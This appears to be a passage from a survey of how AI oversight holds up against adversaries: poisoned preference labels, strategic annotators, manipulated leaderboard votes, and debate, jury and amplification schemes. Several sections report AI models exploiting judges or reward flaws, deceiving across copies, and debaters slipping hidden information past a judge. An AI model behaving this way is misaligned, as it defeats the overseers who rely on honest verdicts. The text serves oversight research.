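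Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how easily such errors go unnoticed. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on a public collection of comparisons, after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of them. Swapping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was a better warning sign. This gap halved when about 16% of the comparisons were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

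With half the labels swapped, the votes carried no information, but longer answers still tended to get higher scores. Wu then had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to pick the best. Even at 50% corruption, the score of the chosen answer kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but its score from a reward model trained on the original labels did not improve. A developer who watched only the corrupted model's score would have thought the selection was working. The original labels are an imperfect standard, since the dataset's annotators agreed with its researchers only 63% of the time.

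Swapping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. People's votes on close pairs may be fragile even without an attacker. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between AI answers and then had to justify their choices. On some trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected and called it their choice, and they failed to notice 91% of the time.

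Removing unreliable votes also changes what the system learns. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

### Annotators who exaggerate

A single annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who value different qualities of an answer and want the trained system to suit them. When annotators compare answers, they show how strongly they value a quality by how consistently they choose answers that have it, so they can exaggerate by choosing those answers every time.

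Suppose Farah cares only about brevity and Gil only about warmth. One answer scores 0.5 on both qualities, and another scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, the first answer is worth 1 in total and the second 0.75, so a method that maximizes the total picks the first. But if Farah pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, the first answer appears to be worth nothing to her, and the reported totals become 0.5 and 0.75. The method then picks the second answer, which raises Farah's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers Gil's from 0.5 to 0.

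Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one standard method, a single strategic annotator among any number can deprive the group of almost all the possible benefit. In their example, everyone else has a weak preference for the same quality. The strategic annotator claims a preference as strong as all of theirs combined, for a feature that nobody actually cares about but that the annotator's favored answer has. This is a worst case, because one exaggerator would have much less power over annotators with equally strong preferences.

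A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. But with k annotators, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible total. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections. By this theorem, when there are at least three options, a strategyproof rule that makes no random choices must either always follow the same voter or only ever choose between the same two options.

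Suppose ten annotators each have a different favorite answer, worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but a rule that follows one annotator picks that person's favorite, which is worth 1 in total, even if the rule chooses the annotator at random.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the system can adjust each quality of its answers independently. Their method has three steps.

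1. Use each annotator's comparisons to estimate how much that person values each quality, with a margin of error.
2. For each quality, take the median of the annotators' values.
3. Choose the system that does best under the least favorable medians the margins of error allow.

Using the median removes most of the reason to exaggerate. If Farah values a quality at 0.2 and the median is −0.1, claiming to value it at 10 does not change the median.

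Let d be the number of qualities and n the number of comparisons each annotator makes. Ignoring constants, logarithms and how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, an annotator can gain at most about √(d/n) by misreporting. The system's average benefit falls short of the best possible by at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term arises because the median can differ from the average, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The second comes from errors in estimating the annotators' values. With ten qualities and 100 annotators, the first term is 0.32, and reducing the second to 0.1 would take ten million comparisons from each annotator. A better proof might greatly lower that number, because the known lower bound on the error doesn't include the factor k. Without that factor, 1,000 comparisons from each annotator would be enough.

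Independent adjustment is a strong assumption. Farah and Gil were in conflict because the briefer answer was also colder. The guarantee also covers only one annotator changing their answers while the others' stay fixed, so it doesn't rule out gains for annotators who coordinate.

### Learning from corrupted labels

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) warns that attackers can steer a chatbot toward biased or harmful outputs by corrupting preference labels. Several recent methods try to learn from the remaining good labels.

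Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels to correct the rest. Reviewers in their setting approve or reject single answers. Let μ be the chance that a reviewer rejects a good answer and ν the chance that a reviewer approves a bad one. Then

share approved = (1 − μ − ν) × share truly good + ν.

Suppose reviewers reject 20% of good answers (μ) and approve 10% of bad ones (ν). If they approve 52% of one kind of answer, the share that is good is (0.52 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 60%. Pan and colleagues estimate μ and ν separately for each answer, by making the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar answers. They then adjust the training so that the errors cancel on average if these estimates are right.

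They tested the method on three public datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and corrupting the rest with simulated errors. They measured the reward models' accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of 20 rival methods | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
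| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain came from estimating errors separately for each answer. With one error rate for all answers, R² on HelpSteer fell to 0.10. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained with the corrected rewards also did better on HarmBench, a safety test, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.67 for one trained with the uncorrected rewards.

The simulated errors were random, though some answers were more likely to get one than others. Errors from a coordinated bloc could be harder to correct. The formula divides by 1 − μ − ν, so it fails when μ and ν add up to 1, which happens if the bloc makes the labels on the answers it targets uninformative. A 5% sample may also contain few or none of those answers.

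Other methods don't need trusted labels but rely on a different assumption. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for systems that generate actions, lets training contradict a set share of the labels, such as 100 of 1,000. As with a trimmed mean, the developer has to guess the maximum share of corrupted labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and trains more on the reliable ones. If it measures reliability by agreement, a group that copies the same answers may look reliable. The method also needs labels from several people on the same items, which few public datasets provide.

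Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, separate the cost of corruption from the ordinary cost of learning. Their system gets one comparison in each of K rounds, and an adversary flips up to C of them. The system tries to improve its worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth (α = 0.1). Apart from a factor common to both terms, its total loss is at most about

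√(K/α) + C/α.

Dividing by K gives the loss per round. The first term shrinks as data accumulates, but the second term doesn't shrink if the adversary flips a constant share of labels. Guarding against bad outcomes also increases the loss from corruption. With α = 0.1, the corruption term is ten times as large as it would be for a system that maximized its average result.

These formulas describe how losses grow, but an overseer may want a limit on the losses of a particular system. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, compute one for systems that keep learning from new feedback. In their model, each new item of feedback is corrupt with probability ε. The attacker sees the system after every update and uses what it sees to choose the next corrupt item from a permitted range.

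Their certificate assigns a number λ to every possible state of the system. Suppose that for every state and every permitted corrupt item,

current loss + expected next λ − current λ ≤ c.

Summing these inequalities over many updates cancels every λ term except the first and last, so the average loss can't exceed c in the long run, however the attacker adapts. A computer searches for the λ that gives the lowest c, and the developer can use the result to choose safer learning settings.

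In image-recognition tests with 1% to 5% of the data corrupt, every attack the researchers tried did less damage than the certificate allowed. They also used HelpSteer ratings to train a simple reward model, which computed a weighted sum of features from BERT, an older language model. They found that badly chosen settings left the reward model vulnerable. They left the extension to deep networks, which large reward models use, for future work.

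### Leaderboards built on votes

Crowd votes also decide how AI models rank on some public leaderboards. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, where users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two votes from a dataset of 57,477 from the site was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another in first place. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th.

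Upsets have this much influence because each vote moves a score in proportion to how surprising the vote is. If the scores give a model a 95% chance of winning, a win pushes its score up with a force of 0.05, and a loss pushes it down with a force of 0.95.

The researchers picked those two votes after seeing all the results, and the leaders were nearly tied. Removing two random votes would almost certainly have changed nothing. Still, first place in such a ranking may not reflect a meaningful lead. Rankings of professional basketball teams were also fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the leader. MT-bench, a test that uses expert judges and 80 questions designed to tell models apart, was much more stable. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes.

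An attacker can add votes too. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in an offline simulation that about a thousand votes could alter Chatbot Arena's ranking if the site had no defenses. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and detection of malicious users. The researchers worked with its developers on further measures, including a login, that make an attack considerably more expensive.

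In September 2025, LMArena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). Known-answer questions are hard to use with anonymous visitors. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests using differences in quality between models to decide how much weight to give each user's votes. LMArena now also publishes a range of plausible ranks next to each model's exact rank, which makes near-ties easier to see.

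Some distortions come from the companies being ranked. Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), says developers may test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously. If a company tests ten equally good versions and the typical error in a score is 10 points, the highest score will overstate that version's quality by about 15 points on average. Arena marks a score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release, and these new votes should remove the overstatement.

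Fresh votes don't help when a company has trained its model to please voters. In April 2025, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Willison (2025) reproduces their statement, in which they also promised to add the publicly released version and tighten the rules.

Operators can correct a bias once they find it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes how, in May, the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. Voters in these contests favored the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage when the earlier part of the chat came from a model by the same company. Arena added a term for each effect to the Bradley–Terry formula so that these effects no longer skew the model scores. The influence of a coordinated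 bloc of voters is harder to remove this way, because operators don't know in advance which votes belong to it.

In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses both votes and signs of how the work went, such as whether users downloaded the resulting files or had to retry. These signs can also mislead. An early score for how models responded to users' corrections gave no credit to models that had made no mistakes, and Arena changed it in September.

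### Lotteries instead of rankings

Maximal lotteries are a way to count votes without ranking every model on a single scale. A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins at least half the time on average against any rival. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, by Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues, proposes treating the models with a positive probability as a top tier.

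Suppose model A beats model B in 80% of votes, B beats model C in 60%, and C beats A in 70%. No model beats both of the others. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 1/6, B 1/3 and C 1/2. Against A, for example, the lottery wins (1/6 × 50%) + (1/3 × 20%) + (1/2 × 70%) = 50% of votes, counting a model as even with itself.

If one model beats every rival, the lottery always picks it. In the earlier example, where A beats both rivals by 51 to 49 and B beats C by 90 to 10, the lottery picks A, while the Bradley–Terry ranking puts B first. A company also can't hurt a competitor by adding many weaker copies of a model to the list, because the copies can't change the other models' probabilities.

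Lotteries can still be very sensitive to a few votes. If two of the 100 people who compared A with B switch from A to B, then B beats both rivals and the lottery always picks B instead of A. Khalaf and colleagues show that a small change in the mix of voters can have a similar effect. They propose robust lotteries, which maximize the win rate against the strongest rival under the least favorable mix of voter groups.

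One analysis of Arena's data grouped voters by the language of their questions. The ordinary maximal lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 100%. The most cautious robust lottery gave it 36%, DeepSeek R1 30%, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 27% and Claude Opus 4 7%. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries did better for the worst-served groups and slightly worse for the best-served ones.

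This protects small groups of users, but it may also help an attacker. The most cautious version considers every possible mix of users, including one made up only of the smallest group, so capturing that group's votes could be enough to change the result. The lottery also doesn't distinguish between a model that won its votes by being more useful and one that was tuned to please voters. It gave 27% to the experimental Llama 4, which appears to be the version Meta had customized for human preference.

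## Debate before a judge or jury

A vote can go wrong even when adversaries are a minority, and adding more votes doesn't fix this. Debate is meant to make the verdict depend on one good objection rather than on the number of votes. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take short turns arguing about a question before a human judge, who then picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and the debaters are trained to win. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

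### From a thousand numbers to one

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 1,000. Alice answers 168, which is right, and Bob answers 169. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check all 1,000. The debate, adapted from an example by Irving and colleagues, goes as follows.

1. Each debater states how many primes there are in each half of the range. Their totals differ, so they must disagree about at least one half.
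2. They take a half on which they disagree and split it again.
3. After at most ten splits, they disagree about a single number.
4. The judge checks that number.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Bob's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 168 | 169 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 73 | 74 |
| 751 to 1,000 | 36 | 37 |
| 876 to 1,000 | 18 | 19 |
| 899 only | 0 | 1 |

Bob can choose where to put the extra prime, but he has to put it somewhere. Here he ends up claiming that 899 is prime. Alice replies that 899 is 29 × 31, and the judge only has to multiply to check. For a range up to a billion, the debate would take thirty splits and still end with a single number to check.

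Bob also can't go back and change an earlier count. Irving and colleagues measured how much such commitments matter in a game with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit, and it recognized 59.4% of digits when the pixels were random. Two programs then chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the other program had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% when it did not.

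In theory, short debates can settle very hard questions. Irving and colleagues prove that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes an extremely long time.

Arguments about software can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes the step that calls a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version.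 A judge can look up the version number without reading the program.

### One honest party among many

Cryptographers had already shown that one honest party can be enough. In *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) consider a model called refereed delegation, in which a weak computer, the client, sends a calculation to two or more servers. The client is guaranteed the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

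*Specular* (2022) describes a version with two servers. If they return the same answer, the client accepts it. If they don't, the client searches for the first step at which their calculations differ, halving the range each round. This takes about 40 rounds for a calculation of a trillion steps. In each round, the servers send a short digital fingerprint of their intermediate results, which stops them from changing those results later. The client then runs the disputed step itself.

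With more servers, the client can set those that disagree against each other and drop each loser. If one attacker controls eight of nine servers and has them all return the same false answer, a majority vote accepts it, but under refereed delegation the honest server wins its dispute and the client gets the right answer. A later journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a working prototype for Windows programs, tested on live cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one protocol of this kind is in commercial use.

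Delegating a computation to several servers works if one server is honest and the client can run one step without error. Debate also requires the honest debater to find the flaw and explain it, and the judge to rule correctly on the final point. Irving and colleagues note that the debaters must be about equally strong, or the stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute, so they suggest using two copies of the same model. They also keep the debaters' interests opposed, because debaters who shared a reward could agree on a consistent lie. If both debaters accept a false answer, whether by agreement or because they share a misconception, the judge has no dispute to settle.

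### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a weak judge can use a strong debater's help. One AI model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic then agrees or disagrees, and neither model is assigned a side. A weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The researchers compared this debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with known answers.

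They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, even if one kind is much more common. They also reviewed samples of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution instead of summarizing what others said.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
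|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (may be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right ones stayed about the same. Reducing false approvals is more useful for training than reducing false rejections, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended on the prompt's wording and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

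Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also checked less once a critic had spoken. Because both problems occurred in the same pairings, the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

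Rebuttals made almost no difference. Judges who saw only the opening statements did as well as those who saw the full debate, and in the successful pairings the verdicts matched on 94% to 99% of problems. A single independent critique can therefore replace a debate, with less work, when someone only wants a verdict. But the judges could see the whole problem and the whole solution, so one counterexample could be enough to decide the verdict. The result is weak evidence about work so large that a debate has to narrow it down first.

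Elasky and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a passage that was hidden from the judge. The benefit shrank when the judge could read it too, which suggests that some of it came from the debaters finding and quoting the relevant lines.

A judge's accuracy can also be a misleading measure of oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who believes everything an AI says will score very well if the AI is usually truthful. They instead measure how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. If a judge would give a truthful AI's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying AI's answer 0.6, the advantage of honesty is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6) = 0.29. Debate gave honesty a larger advantage than any other method they tried, including consultancy, but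 the trial was small, with 100 school mathematics questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge.

There is less evidence about training with debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model offers a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes this study as the first evidence that models trained with debate exploit flaws in their reward less than models given standard training on AI feedback. It also cites work in which training made debaters better at mathematics but taught them to exploit the judge.

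### A jury in the judge's seat

A jury can replace the single judge. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one remedy for people's tendency to favor what they already believe. But majority voting also means that if adversaries hold five of nine seats, the honest debater loses every time, however good the evidence is.

With fewer adversaries, the outcome depends on how often honest jurors are right about the point they have to decide. The table assumes that honest jurors err independently and that adversarial jurors always vote for the false side.

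| Honest jurors are right | Nine jurors, no adversaries | Two adversaries | Four adversaries | Adversarial share that defeats a large jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 42% | 8% | 17% |
| 80% | 98% | 85% | 33% | 38% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 77% | 47% |

Suppose honest jurors are right 60% of the time when they judge the hospital's whole dosing program, and 95% of the time when they check which version of a library the program uses. Narrowing the question then raises the share of adversaries that a large jury can withstand from 17% to 47%, though further narrowing can never raise it above half.

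A dishonest debater will look for a point that jurors are likely to get wrong. Bob chose to call 899 prime, rather than 900, because everyone can see that 900 is even. If jurors do well on most narrow points but badly on one, Bob will steer the debate toward that one, where far fewer adversarial jurors are enough to change the verdict. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safe a jury is. The honest debater can often help by giving evidence that is easy to check, as Alice did when she showed that 899 is 29 × 31.

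Narrowing the debate also helps little when the final point depends on something most jurors are wrong about, such as a dose limit that has changed. It also can't settle how much risk the hospital should accept, because that isn't a question of fact.

Narrow rulings are much easier to audit. A thousand trusted checks of whole programs would take the hospital's experts about 19 years, but if each debate ends with a point that takes five minutes to check, a thousand checks would take 83 hours. The hospital could then audit often and identify jurors who had voted for something false. These audits would not reveal objections that the honest debater never found.

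### What happened when people and models voted

Carro and colleagues had groups of people and groups of AI models judge debates. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The study had 507 human participants, about half of whom started with a false general belief about their topic.

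Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When the researchers combined answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and when they weighted votes by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Most of that improvement came from the debate, not the vote. The researchers formed the groups from people who had judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, and those people were individually right about 61% of the time after the debate. Majority voting therefore added about one percentage point and weighted voting about four. The percentages imply only about 70 groups, too few to measure such small differences. Letting people discuss the debate afterward did not help.

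AI judges benefited less. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% before the debate to 78.9% after it, though the drop may be due to chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. The researchers then told some judges to start from a true belief and others from a false one, and put them on panels of three or seven. Larger panels were not reliably more accurate.

Discussion among identical judges tended to spread the wrong answer. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority changed their answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for judges in a mistaken minority. On mixed panels of seven, judges in a correct minority changed their answer 11.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for those in a mistaken minority, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels used both different models and different personas, so it isn't clear which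 helped. The researchers did not test voting on mixed panels, and none of the judges were trying to sabotage the verdict.

A persuasive style can mislead a whole jury at once. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit judges' biases, such as jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. The researchers kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so manipulations that haven't been screened this way might have less effect.

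An 8.6-point shift matters more for a large jury than for a single judge. Suppose independent jurors are each right 55% of the time, and the liar's style lowers that to 46.4%. The accuracy of a majority vote of 101 jurors then falls from 84% to 23%.

Judges in the study were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But each of the four stories appeared in only one order, so the stories may explain the difference. Running each debate in both orders, as Irving and colleagues suggest, would separate the effect of order from the effect of the story.

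People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others. This fits the idea that jurors do better when they have something definite to check, although careful people may just be more likely to mention such evidence.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Alice could always tell which of Bob's counts was wrong. In a harder case, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the honest debater knows there is a flaw somewhere but can't find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

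*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offered an earlier solution. In its protocols, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation even if the opponent uses exponentially more, but debaters have to write out the complete argument. For example, whoever wrote the dosing program would have to document every piece of it thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance.

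Prover-estimator debate avoids this by changing who has to find the flaw.

1. The prover claims that the program is safe and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of those probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a point that the judge can settle.

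If the program has a flaw that neither side can locate, the estimator can give many subclaims a low probability. The prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong, so the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

The method rejects some true claims because it requires arguments to be stable as well as correct, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of an argument's subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any one of them is false. If the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. An argument based on many overlapping tests, where no single test is essential, is more stable. The method could therefore reject a sound dosing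 program if the only available arguments for it are long chains of essential steps, which is acceptable when approving a faulty program could kill patients.

Stability has also been hard to define. The definition in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, and three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

### True statements and faulty checks

A debater can argue for the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Suppose a hospital's dosing program is safe, and a debater proves it with true statements but takes every example from one supplier's drugs to get the hospital to buy them. The opponent has no false claim to challenge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom to choose among true arguments.

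In one mathematical model, a debater reports a series of probabilities, and the judge accepts small errors. The debater can bias every report slightly in one direction without losing, and so convey information about a matter the judge never asked about. Each report reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, the opponent also looks for bias that persists over several rounds, which gives the judge more work. The model measures what the debate transcript reveals, not whether it changes anyone's mind.

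People can also make mistakes in simple checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers one AI system that defends a claim and a person who checks parts of it. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks pass. Each additional check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also gives them another chance to reject a true one by mistake.

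Suppose a false claim has at most a 52.5% chance of passing each check, counting the person's mistakes, and a true claim has a 98% chance. The hospital wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

| Checks required | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.6% | 92% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 89% |

Only five checks meet both targets. Zhang and colleagues also show that several small checks can succeed where one large check with the same total effort fails, if each small check is easy enough. Their guarantees hold only if someone knows how often checks miss a false claim and how often people carry them out wrongly. Their simulations used AI models in both roles, so they did not measure human errors.

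An honest opponent can make checking much more efficient. For example, suppose an organizer is checking a conference schedule that violates one of its 1,000 requirements. Checking one requirement at random finds the violation one time in a thousand, while an opponent who knows where it is can point to it at once. A jury can then reduce the risk of a mistake in that one check. If three honest jurors each check correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 99.3% of the time.

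### Resolving disagreements without a contest

Debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, which isn't always the same as informing the judge. An alternative called disagreement resolution borrows from human mediation. AI models work together to list where they disagree and examine the evidence on each point, rather than defending fixed positions. They then either agree or identify the crux, the specific claim on which their disagreement depends. In one set of tests, less expert AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution, compared with 49.2% with standard debate.

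This is a large improvement, but it depends on cooperation. A dishonest model could pretend to be persuaded, hide the real crux or substitute a harmless one, and a partner trained to seek agreement has less reason to expose the deception than a debater who wins by doing so. Agreement can also come from conformity. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three identical AI judges to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. An overseer could use disagreement resolution to find the crux, then have a separate critic attack any agreement before a judge or jury rules on it.

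## Amplification by dividing a question among many workers

Debate examines only the part of an answer that the debaters dispute, while amplification has someone work on every part. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification for tasks too large for one person to do or judge, such as designing a city's transit system. A person splits the question, copies of an AI model answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies more useful in the next round.

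Reviewers who vote on the same question can outvote one who is mistaken. Amplification gives each worker a different question, so a single mistake may make the final answer wrong.

### Learning from a team of copies

To compare two transit plans, a person might ask one copy of the model which plan is more useful, another which costs less, and another what could go wrong. Each of these questions can be split again, for example cost into construction and maintenance. The person still decides how much cost matters compared with usefulness, and the model is supposed to learn such value judgments along with the facts.

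Training repeats four steps.

1. The person answers sample questions with help from copies of the model, while software records every subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.
3. This imitator works with copies of the main model to answer many more questions.
4. The main model learns to give those answers directly.

At first the main model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can answer unaided. Once it has learned those answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions. The finished model answers in one step and may not reason the way the team did, so an overseer can't check its answer part by part.

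Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small puzzles. In one, the task is to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. To find its place after 40 shuffles, the system finds its place after 20, then finds where an item in that place would go after 20 more. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

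A hand-written program split the questions in these tests, and the basic facts returned about each puzzle were always correct. The tests therefore do not show whether people can split real problems. Even in these tests, accuracy was slightly lower on questions that needed more levels of splitting, because each answer relied on several others.

The proposal also assumes that every worker is trying to help. Christiano and colleagues expected copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people, because training gives the copies no goal except solving the problem they are given. The assumption may not hold for a crowd of strangers, or for a model that has learned to deceive, since all its copies would have learned to deceive too.

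### One wrong part can decide the answer

Suppose the hospital splits its review of the dosing program into ten yes/no questions, and the final report is correct only if all ten answers are correct. If there are N questions and each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the report is correct with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that reason in steps.

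| Workers | One worker per part | Vote of three on each part | Vote of nine on each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest, each right 95% of the time | 60% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| One in ten coordinated and always wrong, the rest right 95% of the time | 21% | 56% | 95% |

With the adversaries included, a randomly chosen worker is right 85.5% of the time, and a vote of three is right 94.3% of the time. That would be good enough for many single questions, but the chance that ten such votes are all correct is only 56%.

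The table assumes random assignment. If workers can choose their part, two adversaries among thirty workers can take two of the three places on one part and spoil the report. Overturning a single vote of all thirty workers would take about fourteen adversaries.

Honest workers can do similar damage when one part is misleading. Suppose they are right 95% of the time on nine parts but only 20% of the time on the tenth, perhaps because the standard textbook gives an outdated dose limit. With one worker per part, the report is right 13% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three workers on each part lowers this to 10%, because it makes a wrong answer to the tenth part more likely.

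Some errors come from how the parts fit together, which no worker checks. For example, one worker might confirm that the program multiplies a patient's weight by the dose per kilogram, and another that the admission form records every patient's weight. Both are right, but if the form records pounds, patients get more than twice the intended dose. Asking three workers about each part would still miss the error, because all six would answer correctly. Someone who saw both the form and the code might notice the problem at once.

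Obfuscated arguments are a problem here as well as in debate. Only a few of their many steps are flawed, as *Debate update* explains, so a worker who checks one step will usually find nothing wrong with it.

### Voting inside the tree

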